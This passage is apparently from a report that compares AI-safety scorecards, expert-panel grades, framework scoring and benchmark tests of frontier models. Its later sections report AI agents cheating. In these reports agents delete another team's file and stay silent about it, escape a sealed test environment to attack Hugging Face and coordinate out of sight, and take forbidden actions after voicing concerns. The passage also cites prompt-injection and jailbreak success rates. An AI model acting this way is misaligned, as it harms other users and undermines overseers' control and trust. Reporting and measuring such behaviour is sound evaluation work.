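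The gaps between countries are wider. A Chinese developer that releases open weights may have little to fear from an American state's attorney general. Askell and colleagues also warned that AI companies can move fairly easily, so countries might compete for them by offering looser rules.

A rule can help even if it doesn't cover everyone. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a law that binds only one team, but its effect can be calculated from their model. In the first example, two teams had a 50% chance of disaster. If the law holds one of them at full safety, the other no longer has to cut safety as much to get ahead, so it does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

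Even the bound team gains, because its average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. But if it could quietly break the rule and cut its safety to about 0.70 while its rival's stayed at 0.82, its payoff would be 0.43. A voluntary pledge leaves that temptation in place, whereas a large enough fine removes it. The result depends on the free team fearing a disaster as much as the bound team does, and a reckless company might cut safety much further.

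### A minimum that everyone settles for

A common bar may also become the most that any company does. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", so the law largely requires what those companies were already doing. The law also gives them a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for missing a demanding target but not for setting an easy one.

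Publication limits this somewhat. If Company C writes 90% into its framework, customers, journalists and the legislators who decide whether to tighten the law can all read it. C would therefore do better to write a vaguer commitment, such as "appropriate filters", because it sounds better and is harder to break.

Some proposals would protect companies from liability if they met the minimum. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Company A, whose filters let through 20% of attempts, could then spend millions reducing that to 5% without gaining any more protection in court.

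## Grading companies by expert panel: the AI Safety Index

If the law protects companies that meet the minimum, any pressure to do more has to come from people who can tell careful companies from careless ones. The Future of Life Institute designed its AI Safety Index to help those people. The Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that publishing comparable grades puts companies' reputations at stake.

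### How seven reviewers produce one grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute began by selecting 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
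| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, voluntary schemes, incident reports, lobbying |

The four framework indicators come from SaferAI, which also grades frameworks itself.

The Institute then chose nine companies. It considered the 11 April standings on Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and which companies were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research.

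The Institute's staff collected evidence for each indicator from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had failed to reply since the Index began. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's pause in August or Anthropic's delay in November.

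Seven volunteers reviewed the evidence, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which ones mattered most.

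The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each of the six domains, then averages the six domain scores. Suppose three reviewers give Company A's risk assessment a B, a C+ and a C. On the American scale that the Institute uses, these grades are worth 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0, so A's score for that domain is 2.43.

Each domain counts for a sixth of a company's overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain equally, the three on whistleblowing make up an eighth of the overall score, while each indicator on information sharing makes up a sixtieth.

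The weights that reviewers choose can greatly affect a company's grade. On two of the benchmarks for current harms, Google DeepMind and xAI both scored 0.87 out of 1 (Stanford's HELM Safety) and 0.77 (its AIR-Bench), but Google DeepMind received a C in that domain and xAI an F. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. A reviewer who considered only the benchmarks would have given the two companies much closer grades.

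### What the panel found

These are the Institute's grades, with the overall grade from the previous edition, Winter 2025, in the last column.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) | C+ |
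| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) | Not graded |

Google DeepMind, in third place, scored closer to Anthropic than to Meta. The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all publish structured tests for dangerous abilities, work with outside testers and pay people who find flaws. OpenAI scored slightly higher than the other two on risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of danger and used a wider range of outside testers.

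Companies scored lowest on existential safety, with six Fs and nothing above a D+. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which outscored the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

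Anthropic's biggest lead over OpenAI was in governance, where it scored a full letter grade higher. Only those two companies had published a whistleblowing policy, and even they scored at or near zero on parts of the process, such as standards for investigations. Meta's written policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company.

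The top three did best on information sharing. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a full description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only the description, and xAI published some of its system prompts.

### The arithmetic behind Anthropic's C+

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. These average 2.55, but the Institute gives Anthropic a score of 2.66.

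The most likely explanation is that the Institute averages the exact domain scores and only rounds them down to letters for display. A domain score of 2.6 would appear as a C+ because a B- begins at 2.7. The other companies fit this pattern too. All nine have a higher overall score than the average of their domain letters, and no overall letter is higher than rounding down would allow.

Anthropic therefore missed a B- by 0.04. The next table compares the published grades with those the companies would have received if the Institute had rounded to the nearest letter grade.

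| Company | Average of its six letters | Published score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
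| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

With the other way of rounding, six companies would have had a better grade and only Mistral would have failed. Both ways are defensible, but the headline that three companies failed depends on which is used. The scores are a better guide than the letters, though one reviewer's opinion can affect even the scores. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Anthropic's grade from a C to a B, its overall score would rise by about 0.06, enough for a B-.

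### Whether the order depends on disclosure

The top three companies do best on information sharing, so they might lead because they publish more. One can test this by leaving that domain out.

The table gives only a letter grade for each domain, but each letter corresponds to a range of scores. Anthropic's B+ means a score of at least 3.3 and less than 3.7. Subtracting that score from its total over six domains leaves an average of between 2.45 and 2.53 for the other five. The same calculation gives OpenAI between 2.14 and 2.20, and Google DeepMind between 1.81 and 1.87. The ranges don't overlap, so the three companies stay in the same order, although Google DeepMind's grade falls from a C to a C-.

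A change in the weights is also fairly unlikely to move Anthropic out of first place, because the company leads in every domain except risk assessment. If the other five domains kept equal weights, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment counted for more than half of the total.

The test doesn't fully remove the effect of disclosure, because a secretive company also loses marks elsewhere. For instance, one risk assessment indicator covers how openly a company describes its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. A company that used excellent methods but kept them secret would score badly on it.

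Averaging raises a different problem for anyone who wants a fixed standard. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 3.33, a B+, despite having no credible plan for controlling its most dangerous future models. If the weakest domain decided the grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. However, an average rewards a company for improving in any domain, and readers who care most about one danger can look at the grade for that domain alone.

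### Four editions, with changing tests

The Institute published the first Index in November 2024, with six companies and seven reviewers. It published further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The list of companies has grown, so a company's rank can change because others were added.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare. The Institute kept the same indicators and added the two on safety incidents and military use. The panel stayed largely the same, with one new member, Robert Trager of Oxford University. Mistral joined the eight companies from the winter edition.

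Between those editions, Meta rose two places and xAI fell three. But letter grades can make a small change in score look large. If the Institute also rounded down in December, OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C and Meta's rise from a D to a D+ could each be as small as 0.02 points. DeepSeek's fall from a D to an F must be at least 0.53 points.

The two new indicators could easily explain OpenAI's fall, and perhaps xAI's, but DeepSeek must have lost marks in other domains too. Both indicators belong to current harms, which counts for a sixth of the total, so to explain its whole fall, DeepSeek's score in that domain would have had to drop by more than three points. It now has a D- there, so it would have needed nearly an A in December.

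A company's grade can also fall when its practices haven't changed. Several of the grading scales measure how well a company controls serious harms, and the same safeguards may no longer be enough once its models become more capable. The lower grade may then reflect a real increase in danger.

### How absolute the grades are

The Institute gives reviewers a short description of what each letter grade means in each domain. In risk assessment, a C means partial assessments with "little external input" and serious harms "mostly controlled". An A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests, independent review and "no serious harm potential".

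The results suggest that reviewers followed these scales instead of grading on a curve. On a curve, the best companies on existential safety would have received an A, but they got a D+.

However, the way the evidence is presented makes it hard for reviewers to avoid comparing companies. For most indicators, the companies appear side by side in one table, usually with Anthropic first and Mistral last. At the end of each domain, the reviewer fills in a row of nine boxes. After reading several pages of Anthropic's test results and then "Not mentioned" for DeepSeek, a reviewer may feel that Anthropic deserves more than the C its evidence would have earned alone.

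Part of the scale is also relative, because what counts as "state-of-the-art" depends on the best work anyone has done so far, as it does in the EU's code of practice.

The descriptions also leave much to reviewers' judgment. Suppose Company A tests A-4 thoroughly, lets outsiders check the results, and finds that the model is dangerous. One reviewer might give the company an A for the quality of its tests, while another might give it a C because an A requires "no serious harm potential" and A-4 plainly has some. The Institute provides the scales to support consistency, but it has no rule for settling a case like this.

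Readers can't find out how often reviewers disagree, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0, which is a C, could come from three reviewers who each gave a C, or from two who gave a B and one who gave an F. The written comments show that reviewers sometimes interpreted the same evidence differently. Some found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

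Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies that employ their colleagues and former students. The Institute also publishes the evidence and the scales, so anyone who distrusts the panel can regrade the companies. If it published the spread of grades in each domain, without reviewers' names, readers could see how much the reviewers agreed, and the reviewers could still be nearly as frank.

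Even a perfectly consistent panel would be grading the quality of a company's practices, whereas the limits used in aviation apply to the level of risk. The panel's scales contain nothing equivalent to a figure such as 10 in a million. Two companies with the same practices would deserve similar grades on most indicators, even if one had a far more dangerous model.

### Relying on what companies say

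The Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". In the survey, for example, Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said its framework was still in progress. OpenAI may be behind the others, or it may have judged itself more strictly. The reviewers' evidence sheet lists Google DeepMind's framework as still in progress, which doesn't match the company's answer.

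Some of the evidence doesn't depend on companies' good faith. Outside researchers ran the benchmarks, journalists uncovered several of the incidents, and court cases revealed others. This evidence mostly concerns current harms. It is scarcest for companies' internal practices, such as who may use an unreleased model, where a false statement would be hardest to detect.

### Credit for taking part and for taking sides

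One of the ten indicators on information sharing records whether a company answered the Institute's survey. A critic could say this rewards companies for cooperating with their examiner. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on one such indicator would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. This is small, but xAI, which didn't reply, was only 0.05 points short of a D-.

The Institute has good reason to give companies some credit for returning its survey, because they use it to disclose facts they haven't published. Google DeepMind, for example, used it to share its internal whistleblowing policy. Answering can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after many of its own staff had begun using it, and that it had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities about a model that exceeded its own risk limit.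 The Institute's recommendations criticise OpenAI on both points. Anthropic returned the survey without specifying when its outside tests took place, and so avoided the first criticism. An indicator that gave credit for each substantive answer would be fairer than one that records whether a company returned the survey.

Another indicator is harder to defend. It records whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute describes the statement as its own, so it is grading companies partly on whether they agree with the Institute. A company might take the danger just as seriously but prefer another policy, such as the shared limits that OpenAI has since proposed.

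The Institute defends the indicator by arguing that a signature publicly commits a company to restraint, but it has little effect on the leading companies. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of their executives did. Z.ai's Peng Zhang was the only chief executive of a graded company to sign. Z.ai also answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud did neither and finished 0.01 points behind Z.ai, so those two indicators may well have decided fifth place.

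The scale for information sharing also favours companies with particular political positions, because an A requires a company to advocate stronger safety and accountability standards. A company that disclosed everything but opposed a badly drafted bill might not qualify. Lobbying affects safety, so it is reasonable to record it in a scorecard, but combining it with disclosure in one grade makes it hard to tell whether a B- means that a company withholds information or that it opposed a law.

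The panel isn't neutral about the industry. It includes Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" when the Institute released the results. Such views could make reviewers harsh, but they don't obviously explain the ranking. The Index put Anthropic first, although two of the Institute's leaders later signed the statement that Anthropic is not a safe company.

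### Comparing Chinese and Western companies

Western companies tend to show their safety work through voluntary promises and public reports. Chinese companies deal more with regulators, who require them to register algorithms and pass security assessments before releasing a model. A scorecard based on public documents may miss part of the Chinese companies' safety work. The Institute also cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so the company's silence may not be entirely its own choice.

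Several indicators on information sharing are a poor fit for Chinese companies. One tracks reports to a scheme run by the G7, which China doesn't belong to, and another tracks the EU's code of practice.

The Institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. This can also favour the Chinese companies. In the evidence on watermarks, all three get credit for marking AI-generated text and images because a national standard requires it, whereas Western companies get credit only for systems they are known to use.

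Chinese law is a weaker explanation for missing test results on the most severe risks. According to the Institute, China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI or sets out how to assess them. A Chinese company that has published no tests for help with biological weapons is therefore unlikely to have run them just to satisfy a regulator. Mistral, a French company that can't point to Chinese law, also received an F for risk assessment. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both ranked above Mistral and xAI.

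## Scoring published frameworks and testing the models

A company that got a C from the Index's panel can't find out exactly which sentence or missing test kept it from getting a B. Stelling and colleagues, the SaferAI researchers, made each judgment small enough to check by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They published their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

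They read only the frameworks. In its first round of ratings, in 2024, SaferAI also gave credit for research papers and for the reports companies publish alongside new models. It stopped because large companies publish more, and because a paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped, whereas a framework is a formal commitment.

The criteria adapt Campos and colleagues' risk-tolerance procedure and fall into four groups of equal weight:

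- risk identification, which covers known dangers, unknown ones and the steps by which each could cause harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances and thresholds;
- risk treatment, which covers safeguards and how the company checks them;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who audits and what the public learns.

### From a sentence to a score

A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%.

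Meta's framework did best on risk modelling. Meta wrote that it uses "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and that it maps how each could happen. It also published the scenarios. In one, AI carries out every step of a break-in to a large company's network without human help, even though the company keeps its software fully updated and requires a second proof of identity at login.

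Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for this. xAI got 31%, and the other ten companies got between 4% and 29%. Since 41% isn't a point on the scale, it must be an average of scores on several criteria. Meta probably lost marks because, like every other company, it published no probabilities or severities for its scenarios and scored no more than 10% for updating its risk models with what testers discover when they attack a model. Meta's scenarios describe the attack but contain no figures like the ones Company A estimated for A-4.

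Stelling and colleagues also give hedged promises less credit than firm ones. Suppose A writes in its framework that it "may consider" delaying the release if the filters fail a test. This might get 25%. If A instead promised to hold the model back until outside attackers succeed at most 5% of the time, and named the people who would check, it might get 90%. On a criterion of average weight, this change would raise A's total by one percentage point.

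### The totals

| Company | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
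| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of every company combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, about as much as Company A gained by rewriting one sentence. Anthropic is ahead because of its governance score, as OpenAI averages about three points higher across the other three groups. OpenAI would be first if governance made up less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%.

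An earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, in July 2025, also covered twelve companies and ranked the top two in the same order. The Future of Life Institute reported that SaferAI found risk management weak or very weak at all twelve. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that this finding applied even to companies that promote their work on safety, such as Anthropic.

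xAI's scores show how uneven a framework can be. It matched Google DeepMind on identifying and analysing risks but got only 5% for treating them, which fits the complaint that xAI set thresholds without saying what safeguards would follow.

### How far copying could take the industry

The last row of the table shows how far a race to the top could raise scores if companies only copied the best passages in their rivals' frameworks. For each of the 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues took the best score among the twelve companies, then calculated the total for an imaginary company that had all of those scores. The total was only 51% of the available marks. Reaching it would raise Cohere's score by 43 points and Anthropic's by 17.

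Companies have the most to gain by copying each other on governance. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and only Anthropic described a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades, so an AI company can adopt both without new science and probably without delaying a model by much.

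Copying helps least with analysis and evaluation, the group closest to what supporters of a fixed standard want. The combined score there is only 28%, which OpenAI already has, so it could learn almost nothing from its rivals' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development. That is a fair explanation for the lack of reliable probabilities, but a less convincing one for the lack of a stated risk tolerance, because a company can say how much risk it will accept before it knows how to measure that risk.

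The 51%, like the Index's grades, doesn't correspond to any level of risk. Stelling and colleagues set no pass mark, and they describe their criteria as an aspiration for a young industry.

### What a score for the text leaves out

Company A set its capability threshold at twelve steps of the laboratory task when its own tolerance required eight. It would score well for having a measurable threshold, even though the threshold was too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this, because they score whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could also get credit for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI.

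In practice, it is hard to score whether a framework includes something without also judging its quality. Cohere explained that it had left out nuclear and radiological risks, and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because it considered the research on them immature. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had excluded, so Cohere got little or no credit even though it gave a reason. The low score may be fair, since the reason is thin, but it means the scorers were judging the quality of the explanation as well as its presence.

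SaferAI also has interests in the result. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the procedure and the study that grades companies against it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses this and includes the reasoning for G42's scores, so readers can check them. G42 ranks above Meta and Google DeepMind because of its governance score, and its average on the other three groups of criteria is lower than theirs.

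The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, dropping the pause commitment and adding Risk Reports, so a new score could be higher or lower. Anthropic led by one point, so even a small drop could move it out of first place.

### Older scorecards

In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge compared companies' safety policies with 42 practices recommended by the UK government. No summit had yet asked for safety frameworks in their present form. The Centre called its work a rapid review and invited others to improve on it. Amazon scored 58%. The Centre praised Amazon's account of how it physically protects its data centres, but took off points because the company didn't commit to outside audits or consider sharing more information with governments.

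Percentage scores like these depend as much on the list of criteria as on the company. Amazon scored 58% in the earlier assessment and 18% in the SaferAI study, but that doesn't mean its safety work got worse. The two groups read different documents and used different lists, and many of the 65 criteria come from industries with far stricter safety rules.

AI Lab Watch, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran until September 2025, scored companies in several weighted categories and covered much more than their frameworks. Stein-Perlman had doubts about how much the numbers meant. According to Stelling and colleagues, the site gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while their own study gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. They explain that other scorecards credit things like safety research, whereas theirs rewards explicit promises. Meta's framework had more detail on risk modelling and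 monitoring after release, and Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators to score companies only on what they disclose about their models, such as training data, computing power and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM came first with 95, although it hadn't published a safety framework of the usual kind. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, came last with 14. IBM's score is good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot about its models, but they would still have to judge from that information whether the models are safe.

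### Testing the models for cheating

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on the models themselves. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three forms. An agent may tamper with the program that scores its work, reach a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected. For example, Gray Swan told an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still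 using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, repeats every version five times, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. It has tested 20 models this way, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
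| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results. Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the developers of open models that did badly.

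The large differences are convincing, but the small ones are less certain. Faisal reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. The average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would have very different experiences with the two models.

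A rate also doesn't measure how serious the cheating was. In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A company with a very low rate of cheating could still have an incident of that kind.

The figures also need a limit to compare them with, but Gray Swan doesn't set a level that a safe model must reach. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than every other model in the test, but if a company ran it on a million similar tasks a day, it would cheat in about 8,000 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tasks.

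### Why a company has no single rate

Google DeepMind's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, a much wider gap than the one between Google's best model and OpenAI's best. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Any ranking of the companies therefore depends on which model represents each one.

Testing a company's newest or most capable model rewards recent progress, but most of its customers may use a cheaper one. Suppose Company A's best model cheats in 2% of tasks and its small model in 60%, and customers give the small one nine tasks out of ten. Company A's models then cheat in about 54% of all tasks, but a scorecard based only on the best model would report 2%. Companies rarely publish how many tasks each model handles, so an outsider usually can't calculate the overall rate.

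The choice of benchmark matters as well. Gray Swan also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Attackers given 15 attempts at Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time.

### Attacks on safeguards

Two of the tracker's benchmarks are closer to the A-4 example. They measure how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards to obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

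Company A needed filters that stop 95% of the people who try. The 2.9% rate is below the 5% this allows, but it is measured per attempt, and a determined person will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed about 25% of the time. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate, the figure would be about 47%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A weak attacker may fail ten times for the same reason, while a skilled one learns from each failure. According to Faisal, Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the single-attempt rate probably overstates how well they work against the attackers who matter most. An attacker who gets past the safeguards also may not get an answer good enough to make a weapon. Before a company could use the benchmark to check its tolerance, it would need to know how the safeguards hold up under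 repeated attempts and how often getting past them yields a usable answer.

Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it grades. These ties give it a reason to keep developers happy, though its published results are unfavorable to Nvidia.

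### A second test with the opposite order

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own measurements of cheating in July 2026, and they reversed the order of OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI gave models cybersecurity exercises that required finding a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the exercise or broke an explicit rule, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the wrong system.

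*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for its GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for its GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 9.1%, and its Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. With 475 runs for each OpenAI model, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and either Claude model probably isn't.

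AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the record of each run, including the tested model's written reasoning. It warns that this monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher. The errors might also be larger for some models than for others, because a model that announces what it is doing wrong may be easier to catch. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a forbidden action and then taking it anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

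AISI's results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because AISI tested older models on exercises with strict rules, while Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks. OpenAI may have greatly reduced cheating between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, or its models may cheat more on cybersecurity exercises than on other work. Running the same models through both tests could distinguish these explanations.

### Where the rankings differ

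| Scorecard or test | What it mainly measures | Evidence | Examples of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's Index | Promises, practices, disclosure and behaviour together | Documents, survey, benchmarks, news | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C |
| Stelling and colleagues | Promises | Twelve frameworks | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Promises and stated practices | Safety policies from 2023 | Amazon 58% |
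| AI Lab Watch | Practices, research and promises | Public information | Google DeepMind 20%, Meta 5% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Company information on 100 indicators | IBM 95, xAI 14 |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | Behaviour in ordinary tasks | 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% |
| AISI, cheating | Behaviour in cybersecurity exercises | Records of test runs | Claude models 7.8–9.1%, GPT models 11.4–14.1% |

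Anthropic beats OpenAI on both of the scorecards that grade governance, and its lead on each is largest in governance. Gray Swan's test of cheating doesn't measure whistleblowing policies or risk officers, so this advantage doesn't count there. A board that can stop a release may matter greatly for the next model, but it has no direct effect on whether the current one deletes another team's file. A customer choosing an agent this month should therefore give more weight to Gray Swan's results for the particular model than to the scorecards.

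The two broad scorecards, the Index and the SaferAI study, agree more than their different methods would suggest. Among the five companies that appear in both, Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI second and xAI last each time, and only Google DeepMind and Meta change places. But the scorecards aren't independent, because the Index's indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI. They also score much of the same public text, so a company that writes well about safety could do well on both.

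## Whether companies do what their commitments say

A well-written framework helps only if the company follows it. To check, an outsider has to break each promise into specific actions the company either took or didn't, then look for public evidence of each one.

Suppose Company A promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and to publish the results by release day. A releases its next model on 1 March but publishes nothing until 20 March, when it reports tests that it ran in February. A broke its promise to publish on time but, if the report is accurate, kept its promise to test before release.

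If A had never published a report, the promise to test would be unverifiable, because A might have run the tests and kept the results to itself. If A had changed its policy in February to allow 30 days to publish, it would have revised the promise beforehand without breaking it.

A broken promise is a reason to trust a company less. If outsiders can't check whether a promise was kept, they have reason to ask for evidence. A promise revised before the company acts against it is harder to judge, because the company has been open about the change but has also shown that its other promises may not last.

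Breaking a promise also differs from failing a safety standard, because a company that promised nothing can still fail the standard. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index, refers to commitments in its headline, but its text compares companies' practices with "emerging global standards".

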